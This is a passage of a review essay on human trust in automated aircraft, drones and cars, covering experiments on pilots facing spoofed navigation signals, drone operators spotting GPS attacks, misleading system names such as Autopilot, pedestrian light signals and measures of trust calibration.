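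The false terrain alarm sounded about 150 metres above the ground, just before landing. Of the 30 pilots, 20 broke off the approach and climbed, as their training requires. The other ten landed, seven of whom had recognised the alarm as false. On later attempts, 12 of the 20 who had climbed switched the terrain system off before landing. Most of them said they knew where they were relative to the ground, and the land around the airport was flat.

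The false aircraft caused more trouble. At its normal setting, a collision-avoidance system tells the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot must obey within seconds. All but one of the pilots obeyed every instruction they received at that setting, which meant repeated steep climbs and descents. Pilots who lowered the setting did so after following between four and five instructions on average. By the end of the flight, 15 had limited the system to announcing nearby traffic, and 11 had switched it off. Twenty-nine of the 30 reported at least some distrust of the system and at least some extra work.

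Most of the pilots realised that the other aircraft were not real, but many still silenced the system because responding to it took attention away from flying. This left them without a real protection, as happens when airline crews switch off terrain warnings during spoofing. An attacker can therefore benefit even if the pilot detects the deception.

Smith and colleagues measured trust only during the flight, so their results do not show how long the distrust lasts. In principle, a correct diagnosis should limit it. A few pilots on the glideslope flight realized that the ground equipment was at fault and kept trusting the aircraft. A pilot who thinks her own receiver is broken may distrust it long after the attack ends, as she would after an ordinary fault.

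### Recognising a signal that looks normal

The false glideslope set off no alarm. It led to a point about two kilometres too far along the runway, which put the aircraft 107 metres too high. Twenty-six pilots abandoned their first approach, at an average height of about 280 metres and with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many said everything had seemed normal until they could see the lights beside the runway, whose colours show whether an aircraft is too high or too low. The other four also saw that they were too high, but corrected their path and landed.

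The pilots then had to decide which parts of the landing system they could still trust. Eight had worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and continued to use the sideways guidance. Eleven couldn't identify the fault precisely, so they abandoned the whole system and relied on satellite navigation or directions from a controller. Both choices were safe in this simulation. If the attacker had also falsified the satellite signal, the pilots who switched to satellite navigation might have been deceived again.

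These pilots diagnosed the attacks better than Gontar's pilots did, but the comparison is unfair because these pilots expected some kind of attack and the researchers explained each one before the next flight. However, they lacked the second pilot and familiar controls they would have had on a real flight. Smith and colleagues argue that the performance of pilots who expect trouble is a best case. Their results are probably a better guide to how trained crews would manage an attack than to whether an unsuspecting crew would notice one.

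### Comparing the camera with the map

An experiment at Duke University tested whether drone supervisors could detect an attack by comparing the camera pictures with the map. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, had 36 people supervise simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main task was to count road junctions in the drones' camera pictures. During an attack, a drone turned at least 30 degrees off course while the map showed a false position.

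Ten to twenty seconds later, the participant received a message that this drone might be under attack. She could then compare the live picture with the map and, if the two did not match, take control and send the drone home. Each participant received 15 such messages over the two sessions, seven of which were false alarms.

Participants correctly identified 78 per cent of the real attacks and 84 per cent of the false alarms. In 47 of the 72 sessions (65 per cent), they misjudged at most one of the six or nine messages. They had practised with the simulator but had no formal training in detecting attacks.

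Zhu and colleagues also report that only 17 per cent of participants lost a drone through a wrong decision. This figure seems to be a mistake, because 12 of the 36 participants, or a third, lost at least one drone. Dividing 12 by the 72 sessions instead gives 17 per cent.

When participants had six drones instead of three, they did not make significantly worse decisions about attacks. But total damage to the drones, which came from flying into hazard areas, more than tripled, while the number of drones only doubled. The higher workload affected route planning rather than the checks that a message had prompted.

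Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, sorted 641 attempts to locate a drone by what the operator compared.

| Feature compared | Share of attempts | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as an unusual building | 17.0% | 19.3% |

The lower error rate for roads is weak evidence that designers should tell all operators to use them. A difference of five percentage points could be due to chance with this many attempts, and operators may have used roads where the roads were easy to recognise. A later analysis, *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), identified two dominant ways of searching for attacks and found no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer.

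In the experiment, untrained people could often tell whether a drone was where the map showed it, but a message always prompted them to check, so we don't know whether they would have thought to do so on their own. The attacks were also abrupt, whereas during a slow drift the picture might look right for several minutes.

### Choosing when and where to check

Since an operator can't check every drone all the time, Elfar and colleagues developed a method that plans a drone's route together with the times when the operator should check it. They treat the flight as a game between an attacker and a team made up of the drone and its operator. The attacker knows the drone's true position, but the drone has only an estimate of it.

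The map is a grid of squares. Each time the drone moves, the attacker can bend its true path slightly without being noticed. A drone whose navigation system shows it flying north may really be going north-east. After several moves, it could be in any of several squares. For each one, the method estimates how likely the operator is to notice the difference, using a survey in which people rated how similar pairs of aerial pictures looked.

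A check is more useful when a drone is passing a distinctive road junction than when it is over a uniform forest, provided that none of the places the attacker could have reached has a similar junction. The method looks for routes that avoid hazards, reach the target and pass through places where checks are likely to succeed. To limit workload, the planner can also cap the total number of checks.

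In a test on a grid of 100 squares, the operator's chance of a correct answer fell as the drone flew further between checks. This is because the calculation assumes the worst possible attacker, who has more places to choose from when the drone flies further and can pick one that resembles the planned location. For this mission, the method could guarantee some chance of success against such an attacker only with more than four checks.

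Elfar and colleagues have only partly tested the idea with people. Participants saw a picture of the target and two pictures of places where a drone might end up if attacked, one for each of two routes. Those who had enough time found the places on the safer route easier to tell apart from the target. Those under time pressure showed no clear preference, and said they mostly chose the upper picture because they had no time to inspect the lower one.

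This result points to a weakness in the method, which assumes that an operator's accuracy is the same however busy she is. Limiting the number of checks is also a rough way to limit workload, because five checks spread over an hour are much easier than five in two minutes. Calculating a plan is also slow. Building the model for just eight moves between checks took an ordinary computer about an hour and a half.

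### Why most alarms may be false

In the Duke experiment, slightly more than half of the messages concerned real attacks. Attacks on most drones are presumably much rarer, so an operator's alarm there is more likely to be false. Suppose she misses 15 per cent of attacks, raises a false alarm in 15 per cent of checks on drones that are not under attack, and 1 per cent of all checks involve an attack. The results for 10,000 checks would be as follows.

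| Drone | Operator raises an alarm | Operator is satisfied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not under attack | 1,485 | 8,415 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,570 | 8,430 | 10,000 |

Only 85 of the 1,570 alarms are right, or about 5 per cent. If half the drones were under attack, an operator with the same skill would be right in 85 per cent of her alarms. Here, so many drones are healthy that her false alarms outnumber the attacks she finds.

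An alarm with a 5 per cent chance of being right can still justify a second look. If a second check also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first, the chance that the drone is really under attack is

(0.85² × 0.01) / (0.85² × 0.01 + 0.15² × 0.99) ≈ 0.24

or 24 per cent. A third independent alarm would raise it to 65 per cent. But each additional requirement also lets more attacks through. A company that acts only after two alarms catches 72 per cent of attacks instead of 85.

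Independent confirmation is hard to get. If an old map is missing a new housing estate, the operator will probably make the same mistake when she looks again, and a colleague may make it too. A motion sensor that disagrees with GPS would be much better confirmation, because an outdated map can't affect the sensor.

Location also matters. In a region where 30 per cent of checks coincide with spoofing, the same operator's first alarm would be right 71 per cent of the time. Telling her that other aircraft nearby are reporting interference therefore makes her alarms easier to interpret, even if it doesn't improve her ability to spot spoofing.

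### When a teammate gives false information

Some drone crews will work with an artificial teammate that flies the aircraft and exchanges messages with them. Demir, McNeese and Cooke summarise three experiments with such crews in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*. In one of them, the crews faced technical failures and a cyber-attack. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams Operating Remotely Piloted Aircraft* describes a simulated hijacking in which the artificial teammate gave the crew false information about the aircraft's destination.

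Twenty-two teams took part, each with two human members. The attack happened only once, in the last mission, and the researchers left it out of this analysis to concentrate on other failures. The analysis therefore does not report how many teams detected the false information.

The scenario matters because the crew has to question a colleague as well as an instrument, and a hijacked teammate could explain away any discrepancy the crew mentioned. The teams in this experiment also dealt with other failures, including some in which the teammate misunderstood them or made mistakes. A crew with that experience might well take a false destination for another mistake, correct it and keep listening to the teammate.

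### Which defences help?

The most reliable clues in these experiments came from sources the attacker had not tampered with, such as the runway lights or the drone's camera. Such a source helps only if it is available when needed and the operator looks at it. Fog hides runway lights, and a camera picture of open sea gives little information about position. Software can compare sources such as GPS and motion sensors continuously, so designers should not leave that comparison to a person. The operator's judgement is more valuable for pictures that are hard for software to interpret.

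Digital signatures would spare the operator some of this work. However, the messages behind the false aircraft warnings carry no authentication, and Smith and colleagues found no prospect of building such protection into aircraft systems soon. A signature also proves only who sent a message, so if an attacker has taken over an artificial teammate, its false messages may still carry a valid signature.

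Most of the pilots failed to think of an attack as a possible explanation, and training could help with this. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019), about attacks on an uncrewed ground vehicle, notes that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems, not to suspect them. In civil aviation, EASA's *How are pilots prepared for the growing threat posed by cyber-attacks* (2018) announced plans to add cybersecurity to pilots' theoretical training. The French authority DGAC has since worked with Israeli authorities and an airline on an experiment on whether pilots need such training.

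Twenty-eight of the 30 pilots in Smith's study thought that simulator training for attacks would be valuable, although they said so to the researcher who had run the simulation. Some also warned that it could teach pilots to ignore genuine alarms. This is a serious concern because attacks are rare. Suppose training reduces an operator's misses from 15 to 5 per cent but makes her so suspicious that her false alarms double to 30 per cent. If attacks occur in 1 per cent of checks, only 3 per cent of her alarms will be right. Training should therefore teach operators how to test a suspicion, such as by checking a source that doesn't depend on the doubtful signal.

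Warnings can suggest the right explanation when an operator needs it. In Gontar's experiment, a genuine warning raised the number of correct turns from four to seven out of ten, while a false one lowered it from eleven to eight out of eleven. Neither change was statistically significant. If the true effects were this large, warnings would prevent more wrong turns than they caused only if at least about half of them were genuine. If 5 per cent were genuine, 100 warnings would prevent one or two wrong turns and cause about 26.

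The warning in that experiment was deliberately vague, and the pilots wanted to know which equipment was affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that name the affected system, state how certain the threat is and suggest what to do. For example, the warning "GPS and motion sensors disagree by 60 metres; compare the camera with the map" would give a drone supervisor a likely cause and a quick way to test it. If the warning were false, she would lose only a few seconds. But Gontar's pilots heard just one warning each, and nobody knows whether a supervisor would keep checking after twenty false warnings.

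## Do names, displays and human-like features make people trust too much?

The company that built a vehicle can also give its operator a wrong idea of it, without any attacker. The company may falsely claim that a car needs no supervision. It may say something true that suggests too much, as when a brochure for a hands-free motorway system shows a driver leaning back with her hands behind her head. A design can also have an effect nobody intended. If a robotaxi flashes a light to tell one pedestrian that it is giving way, another pedestrian may see the light and step out in front of it.

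Deception requires an intention to mislead, so the flashing light is not deceptive, and the brochure is deceptive only if the company wanted buyers to expect too much. Leaving out information can also mislead people, as when robotaxi companies don't disclose how often remote staff step in. Researchers can measure what people believe after hearing a name, a description or a voice, whatever the company intended.

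### What people read into a name

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports the results of a 2018 telephone survey in which the insurers' institute IIHS asked 2,005 drivers about Level 2 systems. The drivers heard only the names of five systems (Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist), without the brands or any other information, according to Ratchet+Wrench (2019). Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. Six per cent thought they could doze off, Digital Trends reported. Drivers were also more likely to consider other activities safe with Autopilot than with the other four systems.

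These expectations did not match the cars. Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions, while Tesla's manual described Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature".

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, and suggested that the IIHS should also object to the word "automobile". The first objection is partly right, because the survey shows what the name suggests to people who know only the name. It does not show what owners believe after months of driving.

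*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes the IIHS's later survey of owners who regularly used Autopilot, Super Cruise or ProPILOT. Some were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, and many said they had needed to take over suddenly, sometimes while doing something they were not supposed to do. This survey can't isolate the effect of a name either, because the owners differed between systems. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

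*What's In A Name?* (2018), by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40 per cent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. The figure combines several names, and some of these people may have expected the same of any new car.

### One car, two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested the effect of a system's name separately from that of the car. The researchers recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and had them all drive the same Cadillac with Super Cruise, with its logos covered. They told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half that it was called "AutonoDrive". The drivers learned how to use it from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

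The DriveAssist and AutonoDrive materials contained the same basic safety information and nothing false. The DriveAssist material stressed the system's limits and showed a driver with her hands in her lap, near the wheel. The AutonoDrive material stressed what the system could do and showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic for most of it but read the limitations quickly, in a flat voice.

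Before driving, 88 of the 90 participants correctly said that they would have to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at all times. Yet in all eight collision scenarios described to them, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group that the car would avoid a crash by itself. They were also more willing to eat or hold a phone while the system was on.

Everyone then drove about 50 kilometres on a motorway. The table shows what they did during the drive and believed after it.

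| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly believed the car responds to vehicles beside it | 16% | 56% |
| Wrongly believed the car responds to vehicles behind it | 11% | 31% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with both feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

After the drive, the groups differed significantly in only three of the eight collision scenarios. The DriveAssist group had become more confident in five of the scenarios, while the AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly believed the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 per cent. An uneventful drive seems to have made the more cautious drivers overconfident too, much as Sheng's students raised their trust when nothing happened.

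The effect on safety is less clear. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so taking both hands off the wheel shows confidence but not misuse. At the end of the mapped road, the system returned control without advance notice, and drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to grasp the wheel. Singer and Jenness considered more than 4 seconds too slow for this situation, and the number of drivers who exceeded that limit did not differ significantly between the two names. In the AutonoDrive group, 23 per cent took more than 5 seconds, compared with 6 per cent in the DriveAssist group, but so few drivers were this slow that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment also varied the pictures and tone of voice along with the name, so it can't show how much the name contributed.

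A German simulator study of a Level 3 car provides better evidence of an effect on behaviour (Körber, Baseler and Bengler, 2018, summarised by Singer and Jenness). Drivers who had read an introduction designed to increase trust looked away from the road more than drivers whose introduction was designed to lower it. In a critical situation, they also took over more slowly and were more likely to crash.

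How people learn about a system also matters. In the Cadillac experiment, people who had watched a researcher demonstrate the system on the road were the least likely to take the wheel within 4 seconds. Car buyers may get such a demonstration from a salesperson. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with salespeople for six brands around Boston, many of whom gave inadequate or wrong information about safety-critical systems.

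### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023 over the names used in the company's marketing, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. The DMV said the advertised cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran, and still could not.

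An administrative law judge concluded in 2025 that Tesla had misled drivers and recommended suspending its licence to sell cars for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the DMV adopted the decision on 16 December. The DMV found that Tesla broke state law by using "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing, but gave the company time to make changes before imposing a penalty. Fox Business reports that this period was 60 days, while ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports 90.

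On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had avoided the suspension by no longer using the term "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the term "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise the system (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla argued, among other things, that the DMV had known about the names for years, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The DMV's knowledge may be relevant to whether it treated the company fairly, but not to what drivers believed.

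The decision concerns marketing, and a misleading advertisement doesn't necessarily cause a crash. When a driver has relied on a car too much, months of smooth driving may have contributed as well as the car's name. Changing the advertisements also does little to alter the expectations of people who bought their cars under the old names.

### Does a warning in the manual correct the impression?

Tesla's better defence is that it tells owners to stay attentive. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, agreed that the manual was clear that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, but said the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (2019).

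In the Cadillac experiment, everyone received the warning and almost everyone understood it, but many still overestimated the car. This suggests that carmakers can't solve the problem just by putting the warning on the screen for drivers who don't read manuals. A driver can understand that she must pay attention and still expect too much of the car because of its name or brochure.

Suppose two drivers are watching the road, as the manual requires, when a lorry in the next lane starts to drift towards them. One knows her car doesn't respond to vehicles beside it, so she brakes at once. The other believes hers does, so she waits a second to see how it reacts, and at 100 km/h it travels another 28 metres in that time.

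A warning can also describe particular limits, but drivers may not remember them. Singer and Jenness cite a 2015 study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove the same route ten times over two months with adaptive cruise control. The drivers tended to forget limits they had learned about in training but never experienced. This is a serious weakness, because drivers most need warnings about the limits they rarely encounter.

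Experience can correct an exaggerated description if drivers encounter the system's limits. In a 2013 simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, also cited by Singer and Jenness, 51 people read different descriptions of adaptive cruise control and then drove with it three times over six weeks. Those whose description overstated its abilities trusted it highly at first but ended up trusting it less than the other groups did. A carmaker that exaggerates may therefore lose its customers' trust as well as endanger them. But if the car fails only once in several years, a driver may first learn of its limits in a crash.

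### A car called Iris

A name that suggests a person may affect trust differently from one that suggests a capability. Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), tested this with 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second used a car that could steer and control its own speed, while an experimenter explained its features. A third used the same car, but it was called Iris and a recorded female voice explained its features. On the second of two six-minute drives, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car.

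People who drove with Iris rated the car higher on human-like mental abilities, such as anticipating what was about to happen. They also scored higher on overall trust than people in the self-driving car without a name. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

This result depends heavily on how the researchers measured trust. People's ratings of their own trust, such as how safe they felt, did not differ significantly between the two self-driving cars. The clear difference was in people's heart rates and in how startled they looked after the collision. Waytz and colleagues interpreted calmness as trust in the car, but a friendly voice might calm people without changing what they think of the car's driving.

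Iris didn't make people watch the road less either. Participants looked away for less than 3 per cent of the time in both self-driving cars, although they had little to distract them on such short drives. The study therefore doesn't show that a voice makes oversight worse. General Motors partly funded it.

The two self-driving cars drove equally well, so driving quality doesn't explain why people trusted Iris more. The extra trust wasn't necessarily overtrust, because if people trusted the nameless car less than its driving warranted, the voice may have brought their trust closer to the right level. A test of overtrust would need a car that drives badly but sounds reassuring.

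People also blamed Iris less for the collision than they blamed the nameless car. They were right to be lenient, because the other driver had caused the crash. If they were equally lenient after the car itself made a mistake, they might fail to learn from it, but the experiment did not test this.

Iris only played recordings at fixed points, so the result may not apply to cars that hold conversations, which Feng wants researchers to test.

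### Messages to people outside the car

Pedestrians also have to decide whether to rely on an automated vehicle, and they have no driver to make eye contact with. Some designers want cars to show their intentions with lights or text. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) found in an online survey of 153 people that such displays increased trust and led people to cross earlier and more confidently. The paper presents this as a benefit, but it is only a benefit if the car actually stops.

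Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested how pedestrians respond when a car's signal is wrong. Sixty people each faced 50 approaching cars in a simulator where they could walk freely. A pulsing band of light meant that the car was giving way. For half of them, the light normally came on one second before the car began to slow, and for the others one second after. After 18 encounters in which the light had been right, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept driving at 48 km/h, less than three seconds from the pedestrian.

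Thirty-five per cent stepped onto the road, but the participants in the analysis almost never did so when a car approached without giving way and showed no light. The researchers had excluded seven people who often walked in front of such cars, since these people seemed not to take the danger seriously. Pedestrians on a real street, where they could get hurt, might also be more careful than the remaining participants. However, the consent form had told participants what the light meant, so they could reasonably believe it.

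Trust in the car fell to about 2 out of 10 and recovered almost immediately once the light worked again. After six correct signals, the light failed a second time. Nobody used to the early light stepped out, but some people used to the late light did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early light had given people time to learn to wait until they saw the car slow down. So the experiment shows only that some people kept relying on the light after it had misled them.

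A light that comes on only after the car has begun to brake did not significantly reduce the number of people who stepped out at the first failure, and it did worse at the second. This is awkward for designers, because such a light seems safer.

On a real street, such a light can mislead even when it works properly. A car may be giving way to somebody further along the road, or the pedestrian may have a second lane to cross. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two-lane crossings in virtual reality with 45 people, most of whom worked in transport or researched it. Some cars displayed an instruction to the pedestrian, such as "Walk", and others displayed what the car was doing, such as "Braking".

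| Displays | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds |
| "Braking" type, first lane only | 8.9 seconds |
| "Walk" type, first lane only | 7.6 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds |

A display in the first lane helped pedestrians decide faster, but displays in both lanes slowed them down. Signals could also mislead pedestrians when only one of the two cars was giving way, mostly when the signal came from a car in the lane they were not dealing with at that moment. Ye and colleagues inferred this from how briefly people looked and waited, so some people they counted as misled may just have decided quickly.

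The instructions misled people more often than the descriptions did, probably because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road, when it means only that this car will stop. Participants still rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying, so a company that asked pedestrians which display they preferred would probably choose the more misleading one.

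## Can trust be matched to what the vehicle can do?

A well-calibrated operator trusts a vehicle as much as its ability warrants. To decide whether to check on it, she also has to consider what a failure would cost and what a check costs. Checking is worthwhile as long as

probability of failure × loss from a failure > cost of checking

Suppose an automated car fails dangerously on 1 in 1,000 trips, and each failure costs 100,000 on average, including injuries and repairs. The expected loss is 100 a trip. If the driver values the effort and time she spends watching the road at 5 a trip, she should watch. She could reasonably stop only if the car failed less than once in 20,000 trips.

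This assumes that a driver who watches always prevents the loss. If she catches only half the failures, watching saves 50 a trip, which is still ten times the effort it takes. If she catches one in 50, it saves only 2 and is no longer worth the effort. The car is still just as dangerous, so it needs a better safeguard than her attention.

### Why experience misleads

A driver who makes 500 trips in this car has a good chance of never seeing it fail:

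0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So 61 per cent of drivers would see no failure in 500 trips, or about eight months at two trips a day. Their experience would be the same with a perfect car. Their trust would keep rising under the success-and-failure formula.

A driver would need far more trips to learn from experience alone that she can stop watching. To be about 95 per cent sure that her car fails no more than once in 20,000 trips, she would need about 60,000 trips without a failure, because a car that fails at that rate still has a 5 per cent chance of completing that many. At two trips a day, this would take her 82 years. A fleet of 3,000 cars making 20 trips a day each would complete 60,000 trips in a day, so the company can collect enough evidence even though a single driver can't. But it has to start counting again if a software update changes how the cars drive.

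Questionnaires are too coarse to detect this kind of miscalibration. A car that succeeds on 999 of 1,000 trips and one that succeeds on 19,999 of 20,000 would probably both get the top mark on a seven-point scale. Yet under the rule, the driver should watch the first car, while the second is just reliable enough for her to stop watching.

### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers measure trust by asking operators about it, observing what they do and recording signals from their bodies. The results often disagree because, as Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, the measures capture different things at different times. Operators fill in most questionnaires after the mission or during a break, reporting what they believe about the machine. Their behaviour during the mission also depends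 on how risky the situation seems and how confident they are in their own skill.

Researchers can record eye movements, heart rate and electrical brain activity without asking the operator anything, but the equipment can be expensive and awkward to wear. Factors other than trust can also affect these signals, and may explain the calmer heart rates in the talking car Iris.

Hartzler and colleagues tried to close the gap in timing by letting participants update a trust rating from 1 to 5 at any moment with a key press. The 28 participants, five of whom had experience with UAVs, used four or eight simulated drones to search for tornado survivors and deliver supplies. The system suggested flight paths, some good and some that led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could accept or reject suggestions unread, or inspect them first.

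Participants inspected 81 per cent of the 841 sets of suggestions. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted 23 unread. Unread acceptance was more common when trust ratings were high, but the ratings did not predict how well participants did on the mission. One possible reason is that people who inspect most suggestions can discard bad ones whether or not they trust the source. Participants also often ignored the prompt for a live trust rating until a researcher reminded them. The team recorded eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance too, but did not report those results.

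None of these measures shows by itself whether trust matches what the vehicle can do, because a trust rating of 4 out of 5 could be too high for one drone and too low for another. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies nevertheless measure only a general feeling of trust.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Many experimenters count how often a person follows a machine's advice. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) note that researchers have used this count to measure both trust and appropriate reliance.

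Suppose a drone advises its supervisor 100 times whether a landing site is safe, and is right 90 times. One supervisor rejects exactly the ten wrong answers, so all 100 of her decisions are right. Another rejects ten answers at random. On average, nine of those ten were correct, so she makes 82 right decisions, compared with 90 if she had always agreed. Both supervisors agreed with the drone 90 per cent of the time, and the drone was right 90 per cent of the time, so a researcher who compared only those two figures would call both supervisors perfectly calibrated.

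Sometimes a person should disagree even with advice that is usually right. In an experiment reported in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), participants searched buildings, half of which contained gunmen. A robot that was right 70 per cent of the time recommended light or heavy armour. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, plus 20 seconds for recovery if the participant met a gunman. A search in heavy armour always took 7 seconds and prevented injury. If the robot was equally accurate in both kinds of building, following its advice to wear light armour led to an average search time of 9 seconds, so participants would have been faster, on average, wearing heavy armour anyway.

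| Robot's advice | Chance of gunmen | Time in light armour | Time in heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 30% | 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 70% | 3 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

A participant who knew how reliable the robot was, and had no other information, should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. She would have agreed with the robot only half the time, although it was right 70 per cent of the time. The advice to wear light armour would have been worth following only if it was wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. The real participants didn't know how often the robot failed, so they couldn't have worked this out in advance.

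Satisfaction with a machine is no better as a measure. Feng describes research on passengers who negotiated with a car that refused to speed. Some rated the car favourably but still tried to get round its refusal.

Separate counts of how often operators accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice are more informative. After inspecting the suggestions, Hartzler's participants accepted good ones more often than poor ones, although only 15 of the 28 said they had noticed any difference in quality.

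### Showing more of what the vehicle knows

One popular remedy for miscalibrated trust is an interface that shows what the vehicle perceives, intends and is unsure of, an approach called transparency. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested it for the US Army in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, using a simulated uncrewed ground vehicle that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Forty-five students, in three groups of 15, watched the vehicle move across a map and answered questions about it.

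The first group saw four coloured icons for the state of the vehicle's battery, mechanics, sensors and communications. The second group also saw zones that helped or hindered the vehicle, such as rough ground or areas of radio jamming. These zones explained why its resources changed. The third group also saw how certain each zone was and the vehicle's predicted state at the end of the route. The displays follow the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving, understanding and anticipating.

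| | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons, forecast and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Correct answers to questions all groups could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

Trust changed differently in the three groups (p = 0.045) and rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. But follow-up comparisons between pairs of groups found no significant differences, and a second trust questionnaire did not show the same pattern.

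The effect on awareness was also unclear. The groups differed in a combined test of four questions, but not on any single question. When asked why the vehicle had lost a resource, the status-only group gave correct answers 31 per cent of the time, compared with 86 and 79 per cent for the other two groups. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the comparison because the status-only display did not contain the answer. The extra information did not significantly change workload on this fairly passive task.

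In the group with the fullest display, 12 of the 15 students named the basic status icons as useful, and nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty display. Operators may not use information about uncertainty even when it is on the screen.

Boyce and colleagues consider their study a pilot because the groups were so small. A larger version still would not test calibration, because everyone watched a vehicle of the same ability. To show better calibration, an experimenter would need to test a display with both a good vehicle and a poor one, and find that it raised trust in the good one and lowered it in the poor one.

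### Displays that adapt to the operator

Extra information takes time to read, so an interface might show it only when the operator needs it. Akash and colleagues built such a system for the armour task. The robot's report had three levels of detail. The lowest showed only whether the robot had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had registered. The highest added seven thermal images from inside the building, which participants could judge for themselves.

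The computer can't observe trust or workload, so it estimates the probability that each is high or low. It infers trust from whether the person follows the advice and workload from how long she takes to decide. The researchers fitted the model to 196 people who had used all three levels. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice 97.9 per cent of the time, and one with low trust rejects it 99.7 per cent of the time. A decision in less than about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload.

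Suppose the computer puts the chance that a participant's trust is high at 80 per cent, and she then rejects the advice. The new estimate is

(0.8 × 0.021) / (0.8 × 0.021 + 0.2 × 0.997) ≈ 0.08

A single disagreement reduces the estimate from 80 to 8 per cent. The computer then predicts how each level of detail would change her trust and workload, and picks the level with the lowest expected weighted total of seconds lost through wrong decisions and seconds spent deciding. The designer sets the weights. With equal weights, the system never showed the thermal images. With 91 or 95 per cent of the weight on good decisions, it showed them when the participant's trust was very probably high, to stop her from accepting bad advice without looking.

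In tests with another 197 people, always showing the thermal images led to the best but slowest decisions. The adaptive systems fell between the highest and lowest levels of detail in both decision quality and speed. One of them led to better but slower decisions than the middle level. The designer can thus choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. But the researchers compared their systems only with fixed displays, and a display that switched at random between the highest and lowest levels would also produce results somewhere between the two. The results therefore don't show how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

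The model also has the problem with agreement described above, because "high trust" in it means little more than following the advice. A participant who sees a gunman in a thermal image and rejects the advice to wear light armour is using the display as intended, but the computer records a loss of trust. If the robot then recommends heavy armour, the system tries to raise her trust again, although nothing was wrong with her trust.

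### Briefing the operator

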